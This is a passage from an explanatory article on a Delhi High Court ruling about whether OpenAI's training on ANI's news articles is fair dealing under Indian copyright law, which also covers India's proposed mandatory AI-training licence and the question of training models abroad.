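3. Courts should read "research" in light of modern technology, so it can include machine learning.
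4. The dealing was fair because OpenAI used the articles only for training, ChatGPT didn't replace ANI's news service, and the technology benefited the public.

An explanation added to the section in 2012 protects electronic storage of works for these purposes. ANI argued that it protects only incidental storage of non-infringing copies. Bansal held that those limits apply only to computer programs, and that the explanation covers temporary and permanent storage of other works. On his reading, India has a rule much closer to Japan's than its clauses on transient storage suggest.

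The second step is the most doubtful. Ramanujan objected that OpenAI may train its models in private, but it does so to produce output for the public. Bansal answered that researchers normally work in private and publish only their results. That is reasonable for research, but it makes "private use" very broad. A company that copied a textbook for all its engineers could also say that nobody outside the company had seen the copies, and a court would have to rely on the fairness test to stop the copying.

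There was little evidence about training, because the articles that ANI used as examples were published after the models' training cut-off dates, April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. Bansal found no factual basis for holding that the training infringed copyright, but he considered the legal question because OpenAI had admitted storing copies. OpenAI also told him that deleting ANI's works would conflict with its duty under American law to preserve training data. This suggests that it still held at least some of the copies it described as an intermediate step.

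Bansal stressed that his views were provisional and would not affect the final outcome of the suit. ANI has appealed to a two-judge bench. It argues that section 52 contains specific exceptions and doesn't permit commercial exploitation at scale as private use or research, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The bench listed the appeal for 5 December 2026.

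### India's licensing proposal

Bansal also thought developing language models would be economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan presents the ruling as a disagreement with a white paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade.

The department's paper, published in December 2025, proposed a single mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. A central body would collect royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee and pass them on to owners. Because one payment would replace thousands of negotiations, Bansal's concern about multiple licences is a stronger objection to ordinary licensing than to this proposal. Developers would still have to pay even if they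 deleted the training copies.

### Training in a more permissive country

Because these rules apply country by country, a developer has a reason to train where the rules are most permissive. The EU has tried to reduce that advantage. As the law firm Slaughter and May explains, the AI Act's duty to have a policy on opt-outs applies to models on the EU market wherever they were trained. But that duty doesn't make a copy made in Tokyo an infringement of European copyright.

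The Delhi ruling may also apply to training outside India. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law can't cover training on servers abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI was challenging a finding in the July judgment that could expose foreign AI companies to lawsuits from Indian publishers. That challenge was also listed for 5 December. If the finding stands, a developer that trained in Japan on Indian articles might satisfy Article 30-4 and still need a defence in Delhi.
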